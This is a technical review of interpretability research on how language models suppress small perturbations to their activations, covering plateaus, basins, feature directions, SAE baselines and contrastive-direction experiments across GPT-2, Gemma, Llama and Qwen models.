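It is unclear whether Gemma models behave differently from other models. Janiak and colleagues mention similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but they don't give the Gemma version or describe what they saw in it. However, both rotation studies of 2026 found clear suppression in Gemma-2-9B.

No published work explains the difference. The 2024 team may have used an older or smaller Gemma model. The methods also differ, since the 2026 experiments rotated activations and measured at the second-to-last layer, while Janiak and colleagues moved between prompts and measured after the last layer, where the residual stream behaves atypically. Gemma could also resist small perturbations and still change gradually from one prompt's output to another's. Running the path experiment on Gemma-2-9B, with measurements at both layers,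 would resolve most of these uncertainties.

### Basins in larger models

The most detailed study so far, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), supports the existence of plateaus but complicates the contrast between real and random activations. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B by rotating an activation through a full circle and measuring how far the output of a block of layers moved per degree. Real activations lay in a basin where the output moved little, and the output moved most about 90 degrees away on either side.

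But random activations with the mean and covariance of real ones also lay in a slow region, whereas in GPT-2 small such activations had no plateau. The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Finlayson's team measured across a few middle layers, often removed the preceding text, and did not match the direction of rotation to the covariance of real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 is much less sensitive along unmatched directions, so using them may make almost any activation look stable. Nobody has run both tests on the same model.

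Pairs of activations distinguished real from synthetic activations much better. Along a circle through two real activations, the output changed slowly near each one and quickly somewhere between them. Finlayson and colleagues call this a velocity barrier. Two synthetic activations usually shared one slow region with no barrier. Barrier height alone was enough to tell real pairs from synthetic ones. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair in 94 to more than 99 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. This strengthens the 2024 finding because it shows that the models separate real activations from one another as well as responding weakly to change.

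Synthetic activations also became shorter at many layers, whereas real activations normally grow. After more layers, their growth became closer to that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually moving the synthetic activations into more natural regions of activation space.

The same study gives better evidence that some regions correspond to meaning than the 2024 prompt pairs did. It found two basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Activations from refusals fell into one, and activations from compliant answers fell into the other. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

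## What produces the plateaus

Only the attention layers, the MLP layers, and the normalisation step before each could flatten a transformer's response to a perturbation. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested these one at a time in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model in the same family as GPT-2 small.

### Freezing parts of GPT-2 Large

They used their curved path between two prompts, with pairs of texts that differed only in the last token. At each point on the path, they calculated

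d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x is the later activation, and A and B are its values for the two original texts. Like the earlier relative distance, it runs from 0 at the first text to 1 at the second.

Plateaus sharpen with the number of layers crossed. To check whether a few special layers cause most of this sharpening, the researchers fixed the number of layers between the patch and the measurement and slid this window through the model. Plateaus appeared wherever the window was, so GPT-2 Large shows no sign of separate correction layers like those in the handmade networks of Hänni and colleagues.

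Attention was a plausible cause of the plateaus because the softmax function, which turns its scores into weights, levels off at both ends. Suppose the last token attends to two earlier tokens, and the second token's score minus the first's rises evenly from −6 to 6 along the path. At five evenly spaced points, the weight on the second token is 0.002, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.998, so it plateaus, jumps and plateaus again.

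To test this, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced the output of every attention layer with its average over the whole path, so that it no longer varied. The curves hardly changed. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared. So the plateaus appear only if the MLP outputs vary along the path, whether or not the attention outputs do.

One caveat is that only the last token changed, so attention drew on the same earlier tokens and played a smaller role than it would if a whole sentence changed. However, Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to the MLP layers in their newer models. They still found basins after deleting all the preceding text except the start-of-text marker, which left attention with almost no earlier context to use.

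### Removing LayerNorm

LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the next layer receives the direction of the residual stream but not its length. This could sharpen a boundary because, in GPT-2 Large, the stream gets shorter near the boundary, and a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. For example, a sideways step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 5 by about 11 degrees.

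Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built this model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by replacing the standard deviation with a constant, which makes LayerNorm linear. Changing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they changed one at a time and fine-tuned after each change, for 600 training steps in total. The resulting model's loss on web text was only 0.014 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 Large with the same amount of fine-tuning.

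The curves were almost identical to those of the ordinary model, with slightly less sharp plateaus. A model therefore doesn't need LayerNorm's division at inference to produce plateaus. It may still need LayerNorm during training to develop them, since this model did nearly all of its training with LayerNorm in place. Other parts of the model may also have taken over LayerNorm's role during fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues encouraged something like this by penalising the model when the spread of its final residual stream varied between tokens, so it learned to do part of LayerNorm's job itself. A GPT-2 trained from scratch without LayerNorm would be a cleaner test.

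### Erasing a change or outgrowing it

That leaves the MLP layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured each layer's sensitivity along the path using its Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes for a tiny change in each input. The square root of the sum of the squared entries gives the layer's average sensitivity to small random changes, which peaked at the boundary between the plateaus.

The peak was wide in early layers and narrow in later ones. The researchers expected this, because the early layers have already pulled most intermediate points toward one end or the other. The stacked threshold layers in the earlier example have the same effect.

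This result locates the plateaus but doesn't quite explain them. To erase a perturbation from the residual stream, an MLP layer has to write its opposite. But the relative distance d can also flatten without any erasing, if the layers make the difference between the two texts much larger. In the table below, the two activations start 1 apart. One made-up layer applies the threshold function to the stream. The other leaves the stream as it is and adds 9 times the threshold function, so the two texts end up 10 apart:

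| Position on the path | Change left by the erasing layer | d | Change left by the enlarging layer | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 9.8 | 0.98 |

The two curves would look nearly the same on a graph. The difference would also hardly matter to a later layer that normalises its input, since interference is harmless when the true signal is fifty times larger. But only the first layer removes interference. Language models probably both remove some interference and enlarge the signal. The component that shrank in *Detecting the Disturbance* shrank in absolute size, which enlargement alone can't explain.

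*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more specific candidate. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the vector a layer adds to the residual stream tends to point partly against the one the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the two is about −0.2, while for unrelated vectors in Llama's 4,096 dimensions it would typically be within 0.02 of zero. The effect is absent at the start of training and grows during it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

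This correction can't produce the plateaus in GPT-2, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it there. They didn't find it in Microsoft's Phi models either, although Janiak and colleagues report stable regions in Phi. The correction would also produce the wrong shape. It grows roughly in proportion to what it corrects, so it would shrink small and large changes alike, weakening the response without creating a flat part or an edge.

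### Chan's objection

MLP layers may suppress small perturbations, but Lawrence Chan, who wrote the theory paper with Hänni, Mendel and Dmitry Vaintrob, argued in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report that one should expect this even from a model with no superposition. Chan assumes that the model usually behaves correctly on the kind of text it was trained on, and that it stores information along directions and reads it off along the same directions.

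The first assumption explains why real activations have plateaus and random ones don't. Text contains many small variations that shouldn't change the answer. Chan describes a multiple-choice question preceded by five solved examples. Five different examples would change the activations slightly but not the right answer, so the output of a model that answers correctly can't depend much on such differences. No text produces a random vector, so answering correctly doesn't require the output to be stable around one.

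The second assumption explains why some directions matter more than others. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to every direction the model reads, so it barely changes any reading. This has little to do with superposition, because in 768 dimensions a random vector shifts each reading by the same typical amount whether the model has 10,000 overlapping features or 768 perpendicular ones. Chan concluded that the experiments were mainly a sanity check of the measuring technique.

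Stefan Heimersheim agreed that the results can't distinguish superposition from its absence, and said the experiments had assumed superposition in order to look for error correction. But Heimersheim didn't accept correct behaviour as an explanation for the plateaus, because it gives a reason for the model to be robust but not the mechanism.

The plateaus seem to arise because a perturbation in an early layer causes less change in later layers when the model starts from a real activation. Heimersheim also considered two simpler explanations. The top answer might survive a perturbation because it had a large lead, but the KL divergence would still reflect the change in the probabilities. Or the late activations might change a great deal and the final conversion to probabilities might hide it, but the earlier check on the twelfth layer counts against this. Heimersheim thought the smaller change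 in later layers still called for some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in the theory. It might be no more than ReLUs that don't respond until their input passes a threshold.

The two of them were mostly answering different questions, but Chan is right about whether plateaus are evidence of computation in superposition. Still, the objection is a little weaker than it seems. To behave correctly, a model has to be steady under the changes that real text causes, and a random direction in activation space doesn't correspond to any change in text. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still fail when someone adds noise to its activations. Weak overlap with the directions the model reads makes the response to noise small, but something in training must make that response flat up to 40 degrees and then steep.

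### Robustness as a by-product of learning

Ordinary training may well produce the plateaus. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) reported much the same contrast in image classifiers, years before anyone looked for it in language models. When the input to a digit-recognising network was moved around an ellipse through three training images, the network's sensitivity dropped sharply near each image. The sensitivity stayed uniform around random ellipses, which pass nowhere near a real digit.

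Part of that drop could come from the output step, because Novak's team measured the sensitivity of the class probabilities. When a two-class network gives one class a probability of 99 per cent, a small change in its scores shifts the probabilities about 25 times less than when each class is at 50 per cent. But the team also counted how often neurons switched on or off along the path, which the output step can't affect, and found fewer switches near the training images too.

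The same study compared thousands of networks that had all learned their training images perfectly. Those that did better on new images were generally less sensitive. Training on random labels, which a network can only memorise, made networks more sensitive, and training on shifted copies of the images made them less sensitive. On this account, plateaus are part of generalising well. This fits Janiak and colleagues' finding that the jumps get steeper with training and model size, since larger and longer-trained models also generalise better. It also fits the result that the tiny transformers lost their borders as they memorised.

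The sharp boundaries also have an ordinary explanation, because learning to classify stretches the space between classes. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured how much a network stretches each small patch of its input space. Very wide networks with random weights stretch all directions around the origin equally. After training on a classification task, networks stretch the space most along the borders between classes. This happened even in tasks with only two input numbers, where the network didn't have to fit more features than it had dimensions. The enlarging layer in the table stretches space in the same way, and here the network learns to do it to tell classes apart.

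If plateaus come from learned robustness, as a result of generalising well, they should be narrower on text that the model predicts badly. Novak's team found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the images a network was most sensitive to were mostly ones it misclassified. If plateaus come from error correction, their width should depend on interference. An activation with 200 active features has much less room for extra noise than one with 20, however well the model predicts the next token. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions against each other in a language model, which would require estimating how many features are active.

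Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect learned robustness, but add that this wouldn't settle whether models correct errors. A model could correct errors even if something else caused its plateaus.

### Basins of attraction

A basin of attraction is a region from which repeated steps of a process lead to the same place. Finlayson and colleagues propose that a model's layers push activations into such basins, so that the model keeps producing sensible text after almost any disturbance. In Llama, a random vector that matched real activations only in length moved almost immediately into a region typical of them. A vector made by shuffling entries among real activations started inside that region and gradually moved to the part where real activations lie.

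This drift could still be error correction, even though a random vector has no original features to restore. A layer that corrects errors by rounding every unit to a whole number also turns meaningless inputs into something that looks legitimate.

The two accounts differ more clearly over new combinations of features. If a model has 10,000 features and 20 are active at once, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible combinations. A model that corrects each feature separately would have a plateau for nearly all of them, including those that no text has produced. A model that pulls activations toward familiar states would instead move an unfamiliar combination toward a familiar one.

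*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* comes closest to testing what produces the plateaus. Choosing latents whose strengths and directions were related as they are in real activations made the synthetic activations behave more like real ones in one experiment, but did not give them comparable plateaus. This favours the explanation based on familiar states, unless the latents were not the model's own features.

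Finlayson's maps of languages in Llama support the same conclusion. They plot how strongly the layers stretch the plane spanned by a Chinese direction and a Greek direction. If the model had an independent threshold for each language, two barriers would cross and leave four regions: English, Chinese, Greek, and both Chinese and Greek. The maps show only three basins, one per language, with barriers that form a T and English as the largest basin. The languages seem to compete for the space. Languages are an unusual case, though, because text is rarely in two at once, and two unrelated features might well give four regions.

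These basins affect what the model writes. To make Llama switch from English to Chinese, Finlayson's team added a Chinese direction to its activations, choosing a strength for each activation that moved it to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On general web text, the model's top choice was a non-Chinese token 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the best fixed strength.

The displaced activations in *Transformer Dynamics* provide limited evidence about error correction. The researchers replaced an activation with the average activation plus chosen amounts of two directions, which removed nearly everything specific to the prompt. If the residual stream then returns to its usual course, it can't be because a layer removed noise from the original features, since those were gone. The model may have recovered them from other tokens, or activations may follow roughly the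 same course whatever the prompt.

### Returning to a surface

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise another possibility, that the model corrects errors without having fixed feature directions. Real activations may lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. The layers could then respond to a small perturbation by moving the activation back to the surface.

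Suppose the model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a layer moves any nearby point back to the circle. At the rightmost point, the layer removes a small horizontal perturbation, which changes only the radius, but keeps a vertical one, which changes the time. At the top of the circle, it removes the vertical perturbation and keeps the horizontal one, so whether a direction is noise depends on the activation. In the theory of computation in superposition, by contrast, a feature has the same direction wherever it appears, so a perturbation along it should be distinguishable from noise at any activation where the feature is absent.

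Moving activations back to the surface would also remove most random noise without any thresholds. If the surface has 20 dimensions in a space of 768, only about 16 per cent of a random vector's length lies along it. The model would keep that part and discard the rest, so its response would be weak but proportional from the start, and would jump only when the perturbation was large enough to land nearer another part of the surface. A rounding layer would give no response until the perturbation reached the edge of the plateau. Most published curves are too coarse at small angles to distinguish a weak response from none, and models probably don't round perfectly anyway.

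There is some evidence that models don't erase all the noise added to their activations. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models could often identify which of two copies of a sentence had noise added to its activations. This wasn't simply because they assigned the noisy sentence a lower probability. The paper speculates that models track how far an activation lies from the surface where activations normally lie. If so, some trace of the noise must survive, or an early layer must record it before later layers remove it. The noise may also have been too strong for any plateau to absorb.

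### How much a plateau proves

These accounts are compatible. Training could favour robustness, and the MLP layers could provide it through thresholds that remove interference. But each account predicts plateaus without requiring more features than dimensions or more functions than neurons. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that plateaus had a 95 per cent chance of appearing if language models compute in superposition and an 80 per cent chance if they don't. Finding them would multiply the odds in favour of the theory by only about 1.2, whereas not finding them would divide the odds by 4. Plateaus are therefore weak evidence for the theory, though their absence would have counted more heavily against it. Stronger evidence has to come from the directions in which a plateau breaks first.

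## Sensitivity to direction and the choice of baseline

The theory predicts that a plateau ends sooner along a feature direction than along a generic one. Testing this requires a set of directions that are probably features and a baseline set that probably aren't but otherwise resemble them. The baseline has been harder to choose. Several results from 2024 looked like evidence of special directions until researchers changed the baseline.

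### Three results from 2024

Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of GPT-2 small's features, so they used differences between real activations instead. They expected each difference to contain a couple of hundred features, about half of them with a negative sign. Starting from one real activation, they moved either toward another real activation or toward a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The output changed sooner when they moved toward the real activation, whether they rotated the starting activation or added to it. They proposed that a real difference concentrates the perturbation on relatively few features, so those features reach the error-correction threshold earlier.

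*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* compared 1,000 perturbations toward real activations with 1,000 toward random ones. The L2 distance rose most steeply at an average perturbation length of 20.6 toward real activations and 26.2 toward random ones.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey tested SAE latents in a four-layer transformer. For inputs that activated a latent, Lindsey multiplied its coefficient by 0 (ablation) or 2 (doubling) and measured how much the model's loss rose. The two changes have equal length and opposite directions, but ablation raised the loss considerably more. A threshold would produce this asymmetry, because doubling a feature that is already present keeps the reading at 1, while removing it changes the reading to 0. So would any response that levels off at high values. Lindsey also compared these changes with random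 perturbations of equal length and concluded that latents are "high-leverage" ways to influence the output, but warned that the results were preliminary.

Wes Gurnee, who led the study of word pairs in Pythia, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, which are never exact, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. If SAE errors were ordinary noise, the two replacements should have had about the same effect.

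Lindsey and Gurnee both used isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so much of an isotropic direction's length lies in dimensions where the activations hardly vary. Lindsey called this baseline arguably weak for that reason. SAEs are trained to reconstruct real activations, so their latents probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter and could outperform an isotropic direction without being features.

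### Subtracting the original activation

Heimersheim and Mendel had avoided that problem by matching the covariance, but their directions had another. Both kinds ran from the original activation a to some target t. Adding a perturbation of length s along such a direction gives

a + s·(t − a)/D = (1 − s/D)·a + (s/D)·t

where D is the distance between a and t. The perturbation therefore adds some of the target and removes the same share of the original. Heimersheim and Mendel had noticed this. A footnote in their report says that their explanation considers only the features that the perturbation turns on and ignores "the slight dampening of active features".

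The dampening is substantial. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations are on average 81.6 apart, so a perturbation of length 40 toward another activation removes about half of the original, while an equally long perturbation in an unrelated direction removes almost none of it. If removing features matters more than adding them, as Lindsey's result suggests, the model will appear sensitive to any direction that points from the original activation toward a target, whatever the target is.

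Rotation discards the part of t − a that points straight back along a, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Real activations share a large common component, so the target usually lies less than 90 degrees from the original. If the target is 60 degrees away, rotating 30 degrees towards it leaves the features that only the original has at 58 per cent of their strength, compared with 87 per cent for a 30-degree rotation in a direction unrelated to the activation.

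### Five directions compared

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with two new baseline directions that don't contain the original activation. Below, r is a real activation from other text and g is a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations. They scaled every direction to length 1. The last column gives the share of the original activation that remains after a perturbation of length 40, by the formula above.

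| Direction | Formula | Original left at length 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | random, no preferred direction | all |
| Cov-random difference | g − a | about half |
| Cov-random mixture | g₁ − g₂ | all |
| Real difference | r − a | about half |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | all |

The two "difference" directions are the ones Heimersheim and Mendel compared. The "mixture" directions keep the uneven spread of real activations but are unrelated to the activation under test. If activations are sums of features, a real mixture is also a sum of features, some positive and some negative, and the constant part shared by all activations cancels.

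Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream just before layer 6 by adding vectors of length up to 101. They used 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens, and perturbed every position. Their main measure was the average KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions.

Both difference directions changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures, so subtracting the original activation has a large effect. Cov-random mixtures changed it more than isotropic directions, which confirms that the isotropic baseline was too weak. Real differences again had a stronger effect than cov-random differences, but real and cov-random mixtures had almost equal effects. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the negative copy of the original activation had probably influenced the earlier finding. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report that expressed less confidence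 in its results on sensitive directions and said the baseline might largely explain the gap.

The subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because both difference directions contain it. Real and cov-random targets have the same mean and covariance, so they are equally far from the original activation on average, and a perturbation of a given length removes about the same share of the original. But only a path toward a real activation leads into another plateau. This fits the figures from the 1,000 perturbations. The targets were about 40 away on average, so the steepest rise came about halfway to a real activation, where one would expect the border between two plateaus, and about two-thirds of the way to a random vector. On this reading, the 2024 experiment was mostly another version of the path between two prompts, and gave little evidence on whether single features are sensitive.

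The null result for mixtures is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a real mixture contains 200 features in equal amounts. A mixture of length 1 then contains each feature at a strength of only 0.07. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a typical overlap of 0.036 with any feature, while a direction along a single feature has an overlap of 1 with that feature. Real mixtures are therefore much closer to random directions than to feature directions, and the theory predicts only a small gap between the two kinds of mixture.

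Daniel Lee's forum write-up of the same experiments reports that, when perturbing layer 2 instead of layer 6, subtracting the original activation had much less effect on the L2 distance at layer 11, although it still raised the KL divergence. Heimersheim and Mendel had perturbed an even earlier layer, so the correction may apply less strongly to their experiment than the layer 6 results suggest. Lee also found that, for short perturbations, the average L2 distance grew in proportion to the perturbation's length. This suggests that the model responds weakly to small changes around a real activation, whereas an ideal rounding layer would not respond at all.

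### SAE directions against the new baseline

SAE errors had looked abnormally harmful to Gurnee mostly because the baseline was isotropic noise, which changes the output unusually little. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE reconstructions change the output much more than isotropic random points at the same distance. But points at that distance along either kind of mixture, which are a better baseline, changed it about as much as the reconstructions did. In layer 6 the match was close for SAEs of every sparsity they tried, while in other layers the reconstructions sometimes changed the output more than the mixtures did and sometimes less.

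*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector. A mixture has no such relation to the activation, so even the improved baseline doesn't match SAE errors perfectly.

Lee and Heimersheim also perturbed activations along individual latents. They chose latents that were active somewhere in the data but inactive in the passage, so that the perturbation would activate a new latent instead of strengthening an active one. All of these directions had more effect than isotropic ones. Some had less effect than the cov-random mixture baseline, and how they compared with it depended on the SAE.

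Latents from sparser SAEs, meaning those with a lower L0 (the average number of latents active at once), changed the output more in all three types of SAE that Lee and Heimersheim tested. This could mean that sparser SAEs find directions closer to the model's features. But Lee also suggests a less interesting explanation, that these latents may simply lie closer to the directions along which activations vary most. The covariance-matched baseline doesn't rule this out, because it matches the overall spread of real activations and not the position of each latent within it.

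The comparison between types of SAE was more surprising. Unlike a traditional SAE, an end-to-end SAE learns to keep the model's predictions the same, and a variant also tries to preserve the activations of later layers. One would expect both kinds of end-to-end training to find directions that matter more to the output, but they didn't:

- At an L0 of about 30, latents from the purely end-to-end SAE had the least effect on the output.
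- Traditional latents had more effect than those of the variant when the perturbation was short, and the gap shrank as it grew longer.

Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end latents spread more evenly over the space, including parts that activations rarely occupy. They also caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs then preserve more of the model's performance.

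The averages over 2 million tokens may hide differences in the shape of individual curves, because an average can't show whether a direction breaks a plateau early or just causes a slightly larger change everywhere. In single curves, mixtures still generally had a larger effect than isotropic directions, but the pattern was less clear.

### Searching for sensitive directions

Instead of choosing directions and testing whether they are sensitive, one can search for sensitive directions and see what they do. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method for this, known as MELBO for short. It has four steps:

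1. Start with a random vector of a fixed length.
2. Add it to the residual stream at an early layer, at every token position, while the model processes one or a few prompts.
3. Measure how far the activations at a later layer move from their usual values.
4. Adjust the vector by gradient ascent to make that movement as large as possible, keeping its length fixed.

Different starting vectors lead to different results, and the search can also force new vectors to be perpendicular to earlier ones. The procedure uses no information about meaning or behaviour, and no dataset beyond the prompts.

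Vectors that are too short have no noticeable effect, and vectors that are too long make the model produce gibberish. For most prompts that Mack tried, some intermediate length gave fluent text that differed in substance from the model's usual answer. Random vectors of that length typically led only to a rephrasing, if they changed the text at all. In one case, a vector trained on a single arithmetic problem made the small model Qwen-1.8B reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11 to 63 per cent. A vector that merely damaged the model seems unlikely to have that effect.

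Mack and Turner infer that a vector with an abnormally large effect for its length must lie along directions that later layers use. But the search doesn't always find something interpretable. Of 32 vectors trained on one prompt in a larger Qwen model, most only changed the wording of the answer.

Mack also tried a shortcut, using second derivatives to find the directions in which later layers respond most to a very small perturbation. Vectors along these directions had no interesting effect at any length. Plateaus would explain this well. If the model suppresses small changes, its response close to the original activation is a poor guide to where the plateau ends, and finding the edge requires a search with longer vectors.

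The theory's prediction about features is that meaningful directions are sensitive. MELBO can't test this by itself, because it selects its vectors for sensitivity and then shows that some of them are meaningful. A test has to choose directions by meaning first and then measure their sensitivity.

### Contrastive directions

A study from May 2026 did this with contrastive directions, the differences between mean activations on two sets of prompts. It used 30 prompts for each side of a concept, matched so that ideally only the concept differed. For example, "The sun rises in the" appeared in English and in Mandarin. Averaging over the 30 pairs should cancel most of what is particular to each prompt and leave the concept. The resulting direction is far more concentrated than a difference between two unrelated activations.

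The researchers tested three concepts in Gemma-2-9B: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. They also tested English to Mandarin in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They took ten prompts that they had not used to build the direction, all from one side of the concept, and rotated their last-token activations toward the other side. They did this at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs, and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

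For comparison, they rotated the same activations along SAE latents and along differences between activations from random web text. These differences are real mixtures in Lee and Heimersheim's terms, which makes them the stronger kind of baseline. In every model and for every concept, the contrastive direction broke the plateau at a much smaller angle than either alternative. SAE latents mostly behaved like the random directions. The result held with additive perturbations instead of rotations, with KL divergence or cosine distance, and at layer 8 of Gemma, although the plateaus were less pronounced there.

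Qwen's output also changed in a sensible way. At a rotation of about 20 degrees, around 80 per cent of its tokens were Mandarin.

### Whether the old flaw recurs

The contrastive result may contain a smaller version of the 2024 flaw. Moving an English activation along "Mandarin mean minus English mean" removes English as well as adding Mandarin, whereas the random directions remove no particular feature. The plateau might therefore end early because the model loses a feature it was using, not because it is sensitive to the new one.

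The original flaw can't recur in full. The direction contains the average English activation, not the one under test, and whatever English and Mandarin prompts have in common cancels in the subtraction. Rotation also discards the part of the direction that lies along the activation. But this last step gives little protection when the direction removes only one of many active features. Suppose an activation in 768 dimensions has 20 perpendicular features of strength 1, one of which is "English". "Mandarin" and "French" are inactive and perpendicular to the rest. After a rotation of 18 degrees, the strengths are:

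| Direction of rotation | English | Mandarin | French | The other 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin minus English | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mandarin alone | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Mandarin minus French | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.95 |
| Random | about 0.95 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.95 |

The contrastive rotation replaces English with Mandarin almost exactly and leaves everything else alone, while the random rotation barely affects any single feature. A difference in the model's response to the two rotations could come from the lost English, the added Mandarin, or both.

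The SAE comparison in the May study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Its main version used the latents most active on the prompt, so moving along them strengthened features that were already present, and that kind of change mattered less in Lindsey's experiment. The researchers also tried latents that respond strongly to Mandarin, and these didn't break the plateau early either. Perhaps adding Mandarin isn't enough without removing English. It's equally possible that the latents don't match the directions the model uses, which would make them a poor test of either explanation.

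The language experiments by Finlayson and colleagues are evidence against erasure as the full explanation. They built an English-to-Chinese direction from the average activations of Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they added it to 10,000 English activations, the model's top token was Chinese 59 per cent of the time, from another script 17 per cent of the time, and otherwise neutral, such as punctuation. Rotating activations along the same direction moved them from the English basin into the Chinese one, where the top token was Chinese. If the perturbation had only erased information about the language, there would be no particular reason for the top token to be Chinese. However, the Chinese output shows only which basin the activation ends up in, not which part of the perturbation moved it out of the English basin.

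Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reduced the problem in a later study by starting from general web text instead of prompts from one side of the concept. A five-token fragment of web text often has nothing to do with wealth or gender, so moving it along a wealth or gender direction usually erases little. At every angle, both of these directions had more effect than the random baseline for at least 63 per cent of the starting texts in Gemma, and the median difference was reliably above zero. This makes it unlikely that erasure explains the whole effect. But the random directions were isotropic, the baseline that Lee and Heimersheim had found too easy to beat. Also, 19 of the study's 33 contrastive directions run from English to another language or to computer code. Most web text is presumably in English, so those directions still erase something that is usually present.

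The same study has a stricter baseline, the average of 30 differences between randomly paired web texts. It is constructed like a contrastive direction, except that the differences have no concept in common. It therefore controls well for the covariance of real activations, but not for how concentrated a direction is in a few features. If each activation has 20 active features and random pairs seldom share any, the average contains about 1,200 features, each with a magnitude of about 3 per cent of the direction's length. In "Mandarin minus English", each of the two features has a magnitude of about 71 per cent. A comparison with this kind of baseline therefore cannot show whether the model responds to a particular concept or to any change concentrated in so few features.

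The choice of threshold for a broken plateau also matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions, but sensitivities measured by KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70. The least sensitive directions never reached the threshold, and the most sensitive passed it almost at once. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions and asked whether the model responds more to the two directions than to mixtures of them.

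One could test for erasure directly by rotating English activations along "Mandarin mean minus French mean". In the example above, this adds almost as much Mandarin as the original direction and leaves English nearly intact. If the plateau broke at about the same angle, the added Mandarin would be responsible. If it broke much later, much of the May result would come from removing English. A second test would apply the original direction to French activations, which have no English to remove. The May study reports neither test. Its result is better evidence for sensitive feature directions than anything from 2024, but the size of the gap probably overstates how sensitive the model is to a newly added feature.

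## Testing whether feature directions are privileged over their mixtures

Comparing candidate features with mixtures of themselves avoids much of the trouble with baselines. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this in June 2026 by perturbing activations along each of two directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, and along combinations of the two. A combination contains only the two pure directions, so if it affects the model less than they do, the reason can't be that the researchers picked an unusually weak baseline.

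An equal mixture of two perpendicular feature directions, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.71 along each. If the model has a separate threshold for each feature, a perturbation along the mixture must be 1.41 times as long as one along a single feature direction to cross either threshold. If the model responds only to the overall size of a perturbation, the two have the same effect at the same length. A larger threshold for mixtures would be a sign of feature-specific error correction, a term Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim coined for error correction that suppresses perturbations along generic directions more than those along feature directions.

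### Rotating toward two directions at once

The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. For each pair of directions, the procedure is:

1. Record the last-token activations at layer 2 for 30 five-token pieces of web text. These are the starting points, or anchors.
2. Remove from both directions the part that lies along the anchor, make the second perpendicular to the first, and scale both to length 1. Call the results u₁ and u₂.
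3. Choose a mixing angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees and form the direction cos(φ)·u₁ + sin(φ)·u₂. At 0 degrees this is the first direction alone, at 90 degrees the second alone, and at 45 degrees an equal mixture.
4. Rotate each anchor toward that direction at constant length, and measure the L2 distance that results at the second-to-last layer. Take the median over the 30 anchors.
5. Find the smallest rotation at which this median passes a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle for that mixture.
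6. Repeat for other mixing angles.

The threshold is half the smaller of the two pure directions' maximum responses, so both are certain to cross it. The researchers made the second direction in each pair perpendicular to the first, which would leave it with little of its original meaning if the two overlapped strongly. They therefore used only pairs with an overlap below 0.1, which keeps the second direction more than 99 per cent aligned with the original.

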